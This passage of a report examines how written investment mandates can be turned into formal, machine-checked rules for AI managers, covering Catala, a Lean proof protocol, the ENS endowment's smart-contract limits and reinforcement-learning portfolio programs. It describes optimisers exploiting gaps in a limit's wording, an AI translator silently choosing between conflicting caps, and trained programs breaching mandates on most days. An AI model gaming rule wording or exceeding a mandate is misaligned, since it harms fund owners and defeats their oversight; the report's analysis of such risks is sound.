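British authorities are less worried about the existing rules. In April 2026 the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that they were taking a "wait and see" approach to AI, replying that current frameworks already apply to it (Financial Institutions News, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026). That settles who is bound by the rules, but a system can comply with the wording of a limit and still take the risk the limit was meant to prevent.

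The evidence on whether AI systems would sell together is mixed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed the crowd less often than financial professionals did. But in the experiments in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), decisions that protected each agent individually led to collective failures.

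## Turning a written mandate into formal rules

An AI manager that optimises against a limit will find the gaps in the limit's wording. Firms that code mandates for commercial compliance software already have to interpret ambiguous clauses, but the software tests only one order or portfolio at a time. A formal specification states the rules exactly enough for a program to examine the rules themselves, for every portfolio they might apply to, before anyone trades.

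### Writing out a clause with an exception

A mandate might say "at most 70 percent in equities, except for up to 30 days after a market move". Drafters include such exceptions because prices can push a fund over a cap without any trade. If shares rise by 10 percent and bonds stay flat, a fund with 69 percent in equities ends up with 71 percent.

Let $e_t$ be the equity share at the end of day $t$, and let $M_s$ mean that the market moved on day $s$. A literal translation is

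$$\text{for every day } t:\quad e_t\le 0.70\quad\text{or}\quad M_s\text{ for some day } s \text{ with } t-30\le s\le t$$

To program this, someone has to answer several questions that the prose leaves open.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| How large a move counts, in which index and over what period? | The market may cross a 2 percent threshold every month and a 10 percent threshold once in several years |
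| Are the days calendar days or trading days? | Thirty trading days last about six weeks |
| Does the day of the move count as one of the 30? | The formula allows that day and 30 more |
| Does a second move restart the clock? | In the formula it does |
| Must the move have caused the excess? | The formula only requires that a move happened |
| Is there a higher cap during the exception? | The formula has none |

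Under the literal formula, a manager with 60 percent in equities could buy shares until the fund held nothing else, as long as the market had moved in the past 30 days. Even a crash would count, although falling prices reduce the percentage in equities and can't have caused an excess. The exception would also be in force on about 80 percent of days if qualifying moves occurred at random on 5 percent of trading days, and on about 27 percent if they occurred on 1 percent.

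CONSAR's test for who caused a breach of a VaR limit suggests a better version. It revalues yesterday's holdings with today's data. Let $e(h,p)$ be the equity share of holdings $h$ at prices $p$. Prices alone caused an excess on trading day $s$ if

$$P_s:\quad e(h_{s-1},p_{s-1})\le 0.70\quad\text{and}\quad e(h_{s-1},p_s)>0.70$$

The rule then requires that on every trading day $t$, either $e(h_t,p_t)\le 0.70$, or $P_s$ holds for some day $s$ from $t-29$ to $t$ and the manager has made no net purchase of equities since the start of day $s$. This version needs no definition of a market move, and a manager can't use the exception to buy shares.

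The rule may still treat withdrawals in a way the drafters did not intend. If a fund of €1,000 million holds €690 million in equities and its owner withdraws €20 million in cash, the equity share rises to 70.4 percent. The fund is in breach at once because price changes did not cause the excess.

### What a program can prove about the rules

A solver is a program that looks for values that meet a set of conditions, or shows that none exist. To prove that a set of rules has some property, a programmer uses the solver to search for a counterexample. If none exists, the property holds for every possible portfolio, whereas testing covers only the portfolios someone thought to try.

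It is useful that the rules never contradict one another. A mandate might set a general cap of 70 percent with two exceptions. The cap rises to 75 percent for 30 days after a market move, and falls to 60 percent while the fund has less than 2 percent in cash.

| Market move in the last 30 days | Cash below 2 percent | Equity cap |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
| Yes | No | 75% |
| No | Yes | 60% |
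| Yes | Yes | 75% and 60% |

The solver would return a portfolio from the last row, such as one with 65 percent in equities and 1 percent in cash a week after a market move. The drafters would then have to decide which exception takes priority. A careful reader would see the problem when there are only two exceptions, but twenty exceptions can combine in about a million ways.

A solver can also show whether any portfolio satisfies all the rules at once. If a fund may hold only equities, bonds and cash, with caps of 70, 25 and 4 percent, no portfolio complies because the caps add up to 99 percent. With a 5 percent cash cap, the only compliant portfolio is exactly at all three caps, and it would stop complying as soon as prices moved. An owner should therefore check that some portfolio would still comply after, say, a 20 percent fall in equity prices.

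The remaining check is whether the rules cover every case. Rao's American portfolio broke its cap on BBB bonds because the coded rule left out bonds without a rating. If the coder had listed "unrated" as a possible rating, a coverage check would have shown the gap before the manager bought the bond. The solver can only check the categories that the coder lists.

These proofs are easiest for holdings-based rules, which mostly consist of sums and comparisons. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024), a paper on testing laws written as code, notes that solvers struggle with non-linear arithmetic. The formula for expected relative volatility is non-linear because it multiplies the weights together. A proof about a volatility limit would also hold only for the covariance matrix the programmer supplied.

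### Catala, a language for legislation

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for laws that amount to calculations, such as those on taxes and benefits. Its design follows the way statutes state a general rule and then modify it in later paragraphs. Programmers copy each paragraph of the law into the file and write its code directly underneath, so a lawyer can compare the two.

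For each quantity, a Catala program evaluates the exceptions first and uses the general rule only if none applies. If one exception applies, the program uses it instead. If two apply and the programmer has not ranked them, the program stops with an error, even if both give the same result. In the mandate above, the last row of the table would produce an error until someone marked one exception as overriding the other.

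Merigoux and colleagues demonstrate Catala on Section 121 of the US tax code, which exempts up to $250,000 of the gain from selling a home, or $500,000 for many married couples. The seller must have owned and lived in the home for at least two of the previous five years. The language has no built-in length for a year, so they had to take the definition, 365 days, from a tax regulation. They also had to decide whether the periods of ownership and residence must overlap (they need not). Formalizing the "30 days" in the equity clause requires the same sort of work.

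Lawyers and programmers write Catala together, with the programmer typing and the lawyer explaining and reviewing. Writing about 15 percent of Section 121 this way took four two-hour sessions. In French agencies, according to Merigoux and colleagues, the legal department normally writes a detailed prose specification, which programmers turn into code, often without looking at the statute. Staff at one agency told the researchers that the specification is often too ambiguous to program, so programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers. In Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*, the interviewees trace the project to malfunctions in programs that calculate taxes and benefits and to the lack of a system for verifying them.

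Merigoux and colleagues also tested whether lawyers can read the resulting code. They reversed one inequality in part of the Section 121 code and showed that part to 18 French law students with no programming experience. After a short question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, and two of those seven had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues find this encouraging after a two-hour introduction, but concede that the study was informal and that the students didn't know American tax law. The other five would have certified code with a reversed inequality, which is more worrying for someone choosing who should approve a mandate.

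None of the three proofs would catch that kind of mistake. If a programmer turns "at most 70 percent in equities" into "at least 70 percent", the rules can still be free of contradictions, allow at least one portfolio, and cover every case. But anyone who saw a fund with 50 percent in equities fail the check would notice the mistake immediately. Reviewers therefore need worked examples as well as proofs.

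CUTECat, a tool built by Goutagny and colleagues, generates such examples. It runs the Catala program on an invented household and records which conditions determined the result. It then reverses one condition, uses a solver to find a household that fits the new conditions, and repeats this until it has followed every path through the code. In their small example, the tax rate is 20 percent, with exceptions of 10 percent for low incomes and 15 percent for families with three or more children. A low-income family with three children triggers both exceptions, which produces an error. The tool uses round amounts where possible so that lawyers can check the results by hand.

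CUTECat generated 186,390 tests in under seven hours of computing time for a Catala version of French housing benefits, which has 19,655 lines including the text of the law. Goutagny and colleagues also planted 20 faults in a restricted version that covered only mainland France and households with fewer than ten children. They deleted or duplicated exceptions or negated conditions, and confirmed that each fault caused a conflict or left a case without an answer. CUTECat found all 20, taking about half a second each on average. This is little evidence that it would find a wrong percentage, which would not stop the program. The result also does not show how many contradictions real laws contain, since Goutagny and colleagues expected mature code for enacted laws to have few.

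Catala helped find a mistake in software for French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the social security code. Merigoux and colleagues compared their Catala version of the rules with the official online simulator and found no differences in the cases the simulator covered. The simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so they read its source code, part of the public OpenFisca project. They found that the code left out an exemption from the income cap for one-child families in overseas territories, a mistake that has since been corrected. *Experience report* describes a more ambitious project, a Catala replica of CRISTAL, the system France's benefits agency uses to calculate housing benefit.

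In earlier work mentioned by Merigoux and colleagues, Merigoux and others reverse-engineered the French state's income tax software. The system, designed in 1990, consisted of 80,000 lines in an in-house language and 6,000 lines of C, and only a handful of experts could audit it. This is evidence that the official calculation is hard to check, not that anyone's tax bill was wrong.

### A proof before every trade

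People translate the law into Catala themselves, but Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, proposes leaving the translation to an AI system. His Lean-Agent Protocol uses Lean 4, a programming language in which users can also write mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step of a proof, so users don't need to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

In the protocol, a compliance officer first writes a policy in English. Rashie's example is "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, then translates the policy into Lean. If Lean reports an error, Aristotle revises the code and tries again. The finished rules go into a store that nobody can alter.

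When an AI trading agent later proposes an order, a separate program intercepts it and collects the relevant data, such as the available capital. If the agent wants to buy 50,000 shares at $200 and the firm has $200 million available, the program formulates the claim

$$50{,}000\times 200\;\le\;0.10\times 200{,}000{,}000$$

If the kernel verifies a proof of the claim, the order goes to the market. Otherwise, the system blocks the order and logs the reason.

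A valid proof guarantees that the order satisfies the rule as written, given the data. For a simple cap, this adds little to an ordinary compliance engine, which compares the same two numbers. Lean is more useful for proving statements about the whole set of rules, for example that no sequence of permitted trades can take the equity share above 75 percent.

Rashie's own example shows why such statements matter. The rule limits each trade separately, so an agent could spend all the capital in ten orders of 10 percent each, with a valid proof for every order. Even if "available" capital shrinks after every trade, ten maximum orders would use 65 percent of the starting capital.

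A proof also does not show that the rule matches what its authors intended. Rashie describes how Aristotle sometimes confuses strictly decreasing sequences with weakly decreasing ones, and how Lean rejects the faulty proof. Lean can do this because the theorem is already fixed. A policy is more like a definition, and "at least 70 percent" compiles as easily as "at most 70 percent". Rashie concedes in passing that the output is correct only "relative to the formalized problem statement", and he names translation as the system's main weak point.

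The Lean-Agent Protocol's way of handling contradictions may make this worse. When two unranked exceptions conflict in Catala, the program stops and people have to decide between them. In the Lean-Agent Protocol, Aristotle repairs inconsistencies until the code compiles. If one clause caps equities at 75 percent and another at 60 percent, Aristotle could choose one of the caps, and the owner might never learn that there was a choice.

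The data can also be wrong. If a system uses minus 1 for a missing price, as Citigroup's did, any purchase at that price has a negative value. This is below any positive cap, so the kernel would accept the proof. A rule that prices must be positive would stop this error, but Lean can't check whether a plausible price is correct.

Rashie reports no test of the protocol on trades. He links to code and a demonstration, but comparing the system's verdicts with those of human compliance staff is still a plan, the first phase of introducing the system. The translation's error rate, which matters most to an owner, is therefore unknown. His estimate of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for rules about who may access which data. He says this is the average time to evaluate an access request against a model written in Lean. It excludes the time needed to collect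 a fund's positions and prices or to construct a proof about a trade.

Given this lack of evidence, Rashie's claim of "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" is far too strong. He also argues that the protocol satisfies the SEC's market access rule because its verdicts are deterministic, while a filter based on a language model could not give the broker the "direct and exclusive control" that the rule requires. But that requirement is about who controls the limits. A broker that let a supplier's AI write its limits and did not review them could have deterministic software and still have too little control over it.

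### Faithful execution of the wrong instructions

A simulation published in October 2026 shows how much can go wrong before an optimiser starts work. Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, consider a client who instructs a wealth manager, who in turn instructs an AI system. The AI chooses a portfolio and a level of service. Among the options that respect every limit and leave both parties at least as well off as under a reference service, it picks the one with the highest value of

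$$\lambda V_C+(1-\lambda)V_W$$

where $V_C$ measures the outcome for the client, $V_W$ measures the outcome for the manager, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the client.

Kurz and colleagues invented four mandates, for a client who has sold a business, a retiree drawing on savings, a client with a debt in foreign currency and a client with concentrated holdings. They used each mandate twice, once with the original liability and once with a corrected one, which gives eight decision states. They then corrupted the instructions in three ways, ran an exact optimiser on them, and judged its choices against the original mandates.

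| Error in the instructions | Where it arose | Result across the eight states |
|---|---|---|
| Client's liabilities set to zero | Disclosure by the client | Two choices break the liquidity requirement |
| Manager's staff costs set to zero and supervision time to 100 hours | Translation by the manager | Two choices exceed the capacity for supervision |
| Client's weight sent as 0.35 instead of 0.85 to 0.98 | Translation by the manager | Four choices change, all still within the limits |

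The optimiser made no mistakes in any of these cases, so testing it against its instructions would have found no errors. Comparing the portfolio with the original limits could have revealed the four violations. The wrong weight is harder to detect because all the resulting choices respect the limits.

In a small constructed example, one option is worth 1 to the client and 0.5 to the manager, while another is worth 0.75 to the client and 1 to the manager. With the authorised weight of 0.75 on the client's value, the first option wins by 0.875 to 0.8125. If the manager mistakenly sends a weight of 0.5, the second wins by 0.875 to 0.75. A checker would have to recalculate the choice with the authorised weight to notice the error.

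Norges Bank's wrong benchmark was a similar error, because the fund followed it while staying well within its volatility limit. A formal mandate for a public fund would therefore have to include the benchmark formula and the objective as well as the limits.

Kurz and colleagues planted the errors in the simulation and invented its mandates, preferences and costs, so it can't show how often such errors occur. The eight states also form four related pairs.

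Correct instructions can still rely on a poor forecast. Kurz and colleagues recalculated the results with actual exchange rates and bond yields from 2022, but kept their invented scenarios for growth assets. On average, clients ended up about €78,000 worse off than with the reference service, which held cash. The chosen services met the client's benchmark when the decisions were made, but the five-year yield then rose by almost 3 percentage points, twice as much as in the worst scenario.

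In a separate experiment, Kurz and colleagues gave AI agents the instructions in three forms, including ordinary professional prose and an explicit statement of the joint objective. All three forms contained the same numbers, and the agents had the same calculators and approval checks. The agents reached the correct decision in all 32 test conditions with each form. This suggests that formal writing helps mainly by making people state the weight, the limits and the missing facts, and that the AI may not need the symbols once they have done so.

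### Who should approve the translation

Someone has to confirm that the formal rules match the prose. In the system Kurz and colleagues propose, a reviewer with no commercial stake assesses the rules and the responsible manager authorises them. For a public fund, this would give the manager the final say on what the mandate means, even though the mandate is supposed to bind the manager. The manager should be able to comment on draft rules, since it is likely to notice any that would not work in practice, but someone else should approve them.

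A legislature has the strongest claim to decide what a public fund may do, but its members are probably no better at reading code than the law students were. They could debate worked cases instead, such as whether a fund with 71 percent in equities should be in breach 35 days after a rise in share prices. An auditor can test a translation without having a stake in it. But choosing between calendar days and trading days is a policy decision, and an auditor who made it would later have to audit its own choice.

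The ministry that wrote the mandate is therefore the best candidate. It knows what it meant, it can amend the text if the translation reveals a gap, and it answers to the legislature. But it may overlook mistakes, as Norway's ministry did with the wrong benchmark.

An auditor could check the formal rules by commissioning a second translation from people who have read only the written mandate. A solver can then search for a case where the two versions give different results. If one team read "30 days" as calendar days and the other as trading days, the solver might return a fund at 71 percent on the 35th calendar day, which passes under one version and fails under the other. The ministry would decide which version is right and report to the legislature any choices that materially affect risk. The comparison can't reveal a misreading that both teams share, so the teams should not rely on the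 same AI model.

Approval should also apply only to a particular version. In the design by Kurz and colleagues, any change to the evidence or the rules cancels the existing approval. Otherwise a programmer who corrects a small bug could change the mandate without anyone's consent.

The mandate must also specify whether the prose or the code prevails when they disagree. If the prose prevails, a manager can pass every automatic check and still be in breach. If the code prevails, as it does in practice when a blockchain enforces the rules, an error such as a reversed inequality is binding until someone amends it. For a fund that answers to a legislature, the prose should probably prevail, and the owner could excuse a manager who relied on approved code in good faith. The owner should not excuse a manager who noticed the error and exploited it. This distinction is hard to draw when an optimiser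 chooses the trades, because it searches for profitable trades that pass the check, whether they pass because the mandate allows them or because the code is wrong.

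## The ENS endowment and its smart-contract mandate

A blockchain can enforce a rule by rejecting any transaction that breaks it, so nobody has to notice a breach and respond. ENS, the Ethereum Name Service, has restricted its endowment's manager in this way since 2023. ENS sells readable names, such as alice.eth, for accounts on the Ethereum blockchain, and the endowment invests money from those sales.

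A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain. It can hold assets and moves them only when it receives an instruction its code accepts. The ENS DAO (a decentralised autonomous organisation) governs ENS through such contracts. According to ENS Labs' *Ethereum Name Service Token Transparency Filing* (2026), each ENS token carries one vote, which its holder can delegate. When token holders pass an "executable" proposal, they approve the exact transactions the DAO's contracts will carry out.

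In November 2022, the DAO chose the firm karpatkey, now kpk, to manage the endowment, according to the fund's written mandate, *2026 Endowment Investment Policy Update* (governance.kpk.eth, 2026). The DAO paid in 16,000 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) in March 2023 and another 16,000 later that year, and approved 5,000 more in late 2024. The firm had asked for an annual fee of 0.5 percent of the fund plus a 10 percent performance fee, according to ENS DAO's *Fund the Endowment (first tranche)*.

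The endowment holds ether, most of which earns interest for helping to run the network, and stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. kpk lends the stablecoins through other organisations' smart contracts, called protocols. It reports to the DAO every month and maintains a public dashboard. kpk's *ENS Monthly Community Update* for July (2026) put the endowment's value at $76.34 million at the end of that month.

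### A permitted and a refused transaction

The endowment's assets are in an account that kpk does not own. To trade, kpk sends a proposed transaction to a second contract, the Zodiac Roles Modifier, which the owner has attached to the account. The Roles Modifier first checks that the sender has the manager's role and that the transaction uses a protocol and function on the permitted list. It then compares the transaction's details with the conditions the owner has set for that function. If every check passes, the account carries out the transaction. Otherwise the transaction fails and no assets move.

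Gnosis Guild's *Conditions*, part of the software's documentation, gives an example rule that uses the endowment's address. It lets a manager swap WETH (ether in a standard token format) and DAI (a dollar stablecoin) in either direction on the Balancer exchange. Only the recipient changes in the last column below.

| Detail of the transaction | Rule | Permitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading pool | The WETH/DAI pool | WETH/DAI | WETH/DAI |
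| Token sold | WETH or DAI | WETH | WETH |
| Token bought | WETH or DAI | DAI | DAI |
| Account that pays | The endowment | The endowment | The endowment |
| Account that receives | The endowment | The endowment | kpk |
| Amount and worst acceptable price | None | Any | Any |

The manager can't send itself the proceeds, but this rule would let it sell at a terrible price. A dishonest manager could exploit that by taking the other side of the trade.

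The endowment's lists are longer. In ENS DAO's *Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions*, token holders approved 16 tokens that the manager, kpk, could sell and 7 that it could buy. CRV, a token that one protocol pays out as a reward, was only on the sell list, so kpk could sell its CRV rewards but not buy more CRV to speculate.

Like a hard block, the Roles Modifier cannot be overridden by the trader. It also has a safer default than a typical compliance engine, because it blocks anything the DAO has not listed. If the DAO forgets to list something, kpk misses an opportunity. A typical compliance engine allows any order that no rule forbids, so a forgotten rule can let through a breach.

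### Changing the list

Until August 2026, kpk needed a token-holder vote to widen its permissions. In March, for example, coltron.eth proposed in the forum thread *Endowment permissions to karpatkey* to let kpk buy and sell the stablecoin GHO on CoW Swap, a trading service. (Many participants in ENS votes go by their ENS names.) The proposal also removed permissions that kpk no longer needed. According to the thread, outside reviewers simulated the coded proposal and found that it had the expected result.

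Holders of 1.22 million tokens voted for the proposal and holders of less than a tenth of one token voted against it, according to ENS DAO's *Endowment permissions to karpatkey* (2026). The proposal needed 1 million votes from a supply of about 100 million tokens. The DAO's contracts then instructed the endowment's account to update the Roles Modifier. An order for GHO that would previously have failed could now go through, and in July kpk lent out $1.5 million of GHO.

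### Limits that rest on reports

The written mandate contains many limits that the Roles Modifier does not enforce.

| Rule in the written mandate | What holds kpk to it |
|---|---|
| Approved tokens and protocols only | Roles Modifier |
| Routine transfers only to the DAO's main wallet | Roles Modifier |
| Target of 60 percent ether and 40 percent stablecoins | Rebalancing every two weeks, monthly reports |
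| At most 30 percent in one protocol | Monthly reports |
| At most 5 percent in real-world assets, such as tokenised government bonds | Monthly reports |
| At most 10 percent in moderate-risk strategies | Monthly reports, using kpk's own classification |
| Stablecoins worth three years of the DAO's expenses, about $49.34 million | Weekly checks by kpk, public dashboard |

There is no limit on drawdown, the fall in the fund's value from its peak, and no contract would make kpk sell during one, though kpk must report drawdown monthly. The endowment was worth $140.14 million in September 2025, according to *Endowment Monthly Reports*. By the following July, falling ether prices and withdrawals had reduced its dollar value by about 46 percent.

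The Roles Modifier's standard conditions check one transaction at a time and do not calculate totals across the portfolio. In July the endowment had $17.44 million, or 22.8 percent, in Fluid, a lending protocol. If kpk moved another $6 million there in permitted transactions, Fluid's share would rise to 30.7 percent, which is over the cap, but no transaction would fail.

The owner can also set quotas, described in Gnosis Guild's *Allowances*, such as a maximum of $1 million of deposits a week. That quota would slow the manager, but six weeks of deposits would still break the 30 percent cap. A programmer could write a custom condition that calculates each protocol's share from the endowment's balances. The condition would be checked only when kpk trades, so price changes could still push a share over the cap. Ether made up 72 percent of the endowment in September 2025 and 53.5 percent at the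 end of January 2026, after its price fell.

The stablecoin floor shows how much depends on someone reading the reports. The written mandate calls the floor "unconditional" and gives it priority over the 60/40 target, yet the endowment held $26.97 million in stablecoins at the end of July 2026. If the floor applies to the endowment alone, as one section of the mandate states, the endowment would be $22.4 million short. kpk would have to sell about 12,000 ether to make up the difference, which is eight sales of the size the mandate normally prescribes.

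Under another section, stablecoins in all the DAO's wallets count toward the floor. The DAO's main wallet held about $16 million in ether and stablecoins that month. Even if all of it had been stablecoins, the total would have been about $43 million, still below the floor unless the DAO's smaller wallets held another $6 million in stablecoins. In its July report, kpk says that the share of ether was above target but does not mention the floor. The DAO may dismiss kpk for breaching any limit, but someone first has to decide which section applies.

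### Prices and other people's code

Checking an address against a list requires no market data, which makes the Roles Modifier hard to manipulate. A limit on an asset's share of the portfolio would be easier to manipulate, because the contract would need an outside price for ether. At the July price of $1,863, ether was 64.7 percent of the endowment. If a faulty or manipulated feed gave half that price, the contract would calculate the share as 47.8 percent and let kpk buy more ether. Gnosis Guild's *Conditions*, the documentation for a newer version, describes a check on the ratio between the amounts bought and sold, which could block swaps at very unfavorable prices but can also use an outside price source.

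The protocols on the list are a larger dependency. On 18 April 2026 an attacker created rsETH, a token meant to represent staked ether, without any ether behind it. The endowment held no rsETH, but it had money in a permitted lending vault that accepted rsETH as collateral. According to *rsETH Exploit*, kpk received an alert at 18:54 and began withdrawing 20 minutes later, and the endowment lost nothing. A list of permitted protocols could not have detected the problem. kpk could leave quickly only because the list also permitted the withdrawals it needed. If kpk had needed a vote to withdraw, the money would have stayed in the vault for days.

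The enforcing software can also have faults. In June 2026, Safe's *Zodiac Module Vulnerability* (2026) warned of a vulnerability in two recent versions of the Roles Modifier. kpk said in its *ENS Monthly Community Update* for May (2026) that it had applied a patch and that the endowment's other protections would have prevented a loss even without one. Version 1, which the DAO had voted to disable in March, did not have the flaw.

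### Whether voters can read what they approve

The DAO votes on code that lists contracts by address, and few token holders could interpret it without help. An app shows the old and new permissions side by side and can describe them more simply. ENS DAO reports that after delegates asked for independent reviews, karpatkey hired a firm called ThirdGuard, partly to reduce "delegate fatigue". The review was less independent than one the DAO might have commissioned itself, because karpatkey chose the firm and ThirdGuard had worked with the Roles Modifier from the start.

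Reviewers like these can catch errors in translating a proposal into code, but they do not establish that the new permissions fit the written mandate. ENS DAO's *Endowment permissions to karpatkey*, an earlier update, states only that the assets in some new lending markets "are considered to conform to the risk tolerance". Some of the vaults involved were kpk's own, though kpk charged no extra fee for them. The near-unanimous vote in March could mean that delegates had checked the proposal carefully or trusted others who had done so.

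### The owners give up the list

In August 2026 the token holders voted to hand the endowment's account to the ENS Foundation, a Cayman Islands company with a five-member board. The count was 1.27 million votes in favour and 480,690 against, with 56,510 abstentions, according to ENS DAO (2026). kpk kept the same permissions, but the power to change them passed to the Foundation.

The endowment's account controls the Roles Modifier, so whoever owns the account can rewrite the list. The DAO used to own it. The owner is now a contract that accepts instructions only from the Foundation. The Foundation's changes need three of five signatures and take effect after nine days, during which the Security Council, a group elected by token holders, can cancel them. The DAO has no role in the new contract, according to a technical review in the forum thread *Next Era of ENS DAO*. The Foundation can therefore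 widen kpk's permissions without a DAO vote.

katherine.eth (2026), in *Next Era of ENS DAO*, argued that daily operations need a legal entity with staff who can be held accountable, and that token holders still appoint and remove the Foundation's directors. The proposal also promised limits on the Foundation, such as a cap of $500,000 on what it could take from the endowment before publishing a budget.

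The Defiant's *ENS Tokenholders Hand Endowment Control to a Staffed Foundation* reports that ENS co-founder Alex Van de Sande decoded the proposal before voting against it. He objected that it removes the DAO from the endowment's chain of control. A critic in *Next Era of ENS DAO* adds that the budget limits exist only in prose and that the Security Council's veto expires in August 2028 unless the Foundation renews it. The proposal text also omitted the address of the endowment's new owner, so voters had to decode the transaction or rely on a reviewer to find it.

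The nine-day delay is also narrower than the proposal described. Endowment transactions were to pass through it "by default", but kpk's trades do not. The delay therefore protects the list without slowing the manager's daily work, as an owner would probably want.

A contract that requires a token-holder vote protects the owners only as well as the voting system does, and token-holder control was already fragile. The Block's *ENS Foundation takes administrative control of $65 million Endowment following tokenholder vote* (2026) reports that in June 2026 ENS founder Nick Johnson assigned himself the votes of about 3.26 million tokens, roughly half the active voting power, and blocked the renewal of the previous Security Council. He can't have cast all those votes for the August proposal, which received only 1.27 million.

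kpk's next request will test the new arrangement. In July it asked for access to more real-world assets and lending vaults, and said it would proceed "in coordination with the Foundation". The DAO's *Voting Period Bulletin* (2026) for August still listed the request as awaiting a vote.

### A fund of listed shares

This form of enforcement works because the endowment's assets can leave its account only through the account's own code. A manager of listed shares, by contrast, usually has legal authority to trade for the fund, and a broker can execute the manager's orders before the custodian hears of them. By the time the custodian is told to settle, the fund already owes the money, and refusing to pay would put it in default. To enforce a mandate in the same way, the owner would have to block the order before it reached the market. The owner would also have to limit the manager's legal authority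 to sign contracts, since a derivative agreed directly with a bank might bypass the broker.

Some of this arrangement would work for a fund that holds shares. A custodian could refuse to send the fund's cash anywhere except to settle purchases or to the owner's account, much as kpk can transfer money only to the DAO. A broker could accept orders only for shares on the owner's list. These controls would depend on the firms' staff and systems, and outsiders could not inspect them as anyone can inspect a contract on Ethereum. Mistakes would be easier to correct, however, because a custodian that spots a mistaken instruction can call the owner, while the Roles Modifier will carry out any transaction that fits its list.

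## Tests of AI portfolio managers against written mandates

Norway's oil fund does not yet let AI systems make investment decisions, though it expects to allow some. At a seminar in March 2026, officials at NBIM, which manages the fund, said the tools still made errors, according to Geo News' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026). Stian Kirkeberg, NBIM's head of machine learning and AI, said that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would eventually make limited decisions while staff monitor them. NBIM already uses AI to analyse when to trade, which lowers its trading costs.

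Staff at Norway's sovereign wealth fund mostly use AI to gather information. Language models screen every company in the portfolio, according to Chief Investment Officer's *World’s Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management*. Within 24 hours of a new investment, they flag possible links to problems such as forced labour or fraud. Staff always review these flags before making an investment or risk decision, the fund says in cash.ch's *Norwegens Staatsfonds setzt auf KI zur Früherkennung von Investmentrisiken*. By September, 200 of the fund's 700 employees were building their own AI agents, chief executive Nicolai Tangen said in an interview reported in Dagens PS's *Världens största fond spår hårdare tider efter rekordvinst* (2026).

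CPP Investments, which invests Canada's public pension reserves, appears to have gone further in its experiments. Its trials show that agents can handle key investment tasks from start to finish, according to *NBIM on AI cultural and organisational integration* (2025). However, an agent can complete a task without staying within its limits.

Every portfolio that an NBIM employee manages already has a written mandate, so NBIM would not need a new kind of rule to put an AI agent in charge of one. How reliably an AI system would follow a mandate is still an open question, but three studies from 2026 offer some evidence. One trains a program to choose portfolios, and the other two test language models on placing orders and judging whether a portfolio complies.

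### Six rules and three kinds of market

In *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) trained programs to divide a portfolio each day among ten exchange-traded funds: five of shares, three of bonds, and two of gold and silver. The programs could not borrow, sell short or hold cash.

Yıldız and colleagues trained the programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The reward was the portfolio's daily return. The training data ran from June 2005 to the end of 2020, and the test period ran from January 2021 to May 2026.

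The mandate had six rules, whose thresholds depended on whether the market was in a "Bull", "Bear" or "Crisis" regime.

| Rule | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum concentration | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Minimum in shares | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| Maximum in shares | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Minimum in bonds | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Maximum in bonds | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Minimum in commodities | 0% | 5% | 15% |

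Concentration is the sum of the squared weights, so ten equal holdings score 0.10 and two equal holdings score 0.50. No fixed portfolio can satisfy all three columns, because a Bull market requires at least 40 percent in shares and a Crisis allows at most 30.

### How to train on the rules

The usual way to teach a program a rule is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it breaks the rule. The program then learns to break the rule whenever the extra return exceeds the penalty. Yıldız and colleagues instead added a term to the training objective that measures how close the chosen portfolio is to complying and indicates which direction it should move.

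For each rule $r$, let $s_r$ be the slack, which is the distance between the portfolio and the threshold. The slack is negative if the portfolio breaks the rule. The rule's score is

$$P_r=\frac{g\big(50\,\min(s_r,\,0.02)\big)}{g(50\times 0.02)}\qquad\text{with}\qquad g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

In a Crisis, the mandate caps shares at 30 percent of the portfolio. A portfolio with 35 percent in shares has a slack of −0.05 and a score of about 0.10. The score is 0.68 at exactly 30 percent and 1 at 28 percent or less. It therefore rewards the program for moving to about two points inside the limit but not for going further, so that the program doesn't become more cautious than the mandate requires.

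The portfolio's overall score is the product of its six rule scores. If the same portfolio also held only 25 percent in bonds, five points below the minimum, its overall score would be about 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.01. During training, the program draws eight random variations of its preferred portfolio and averages their scores to get $\hat P$. It then minimises

$$\text{ordinary training loss}-\lambda\ln\hat P$$

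where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rules, 0.15 in the main result.

The program could also have raised its average score by shrinking the random variations, but it would then have explored fewer portfolios. Yıldız and colleagues prevented this, so only a change in the preferred portfolio could improve the score.

### How often the programs broke the mandate

The table shows results with no outside check on the programs' choices. The figures for trained programs are averages over five training runs, each with a different random starting point. The Sharpe ratio is average return divided by volatility.

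| Portfolio | Days in breach | Crisis days in breach | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on returns only | 96.2% | 100% | 115.7% | 0.76 |
| Trained on returns, sees the regime | 97.9% | 98.1% | 92.2% | 0.69 |
| Penalty subtracted from reward | 33.4% | 56.5% | 58.7% | 0.74 |
| Trained on the rules | 4.8% | 25.2% | 39.8% | 0.60 |
| Equal weights, never changed | 7.2% | 100% | 69.5% | 0.88 |
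| Simple rule-following allocator | 0% | 0% | 58.1% | 0.80 |

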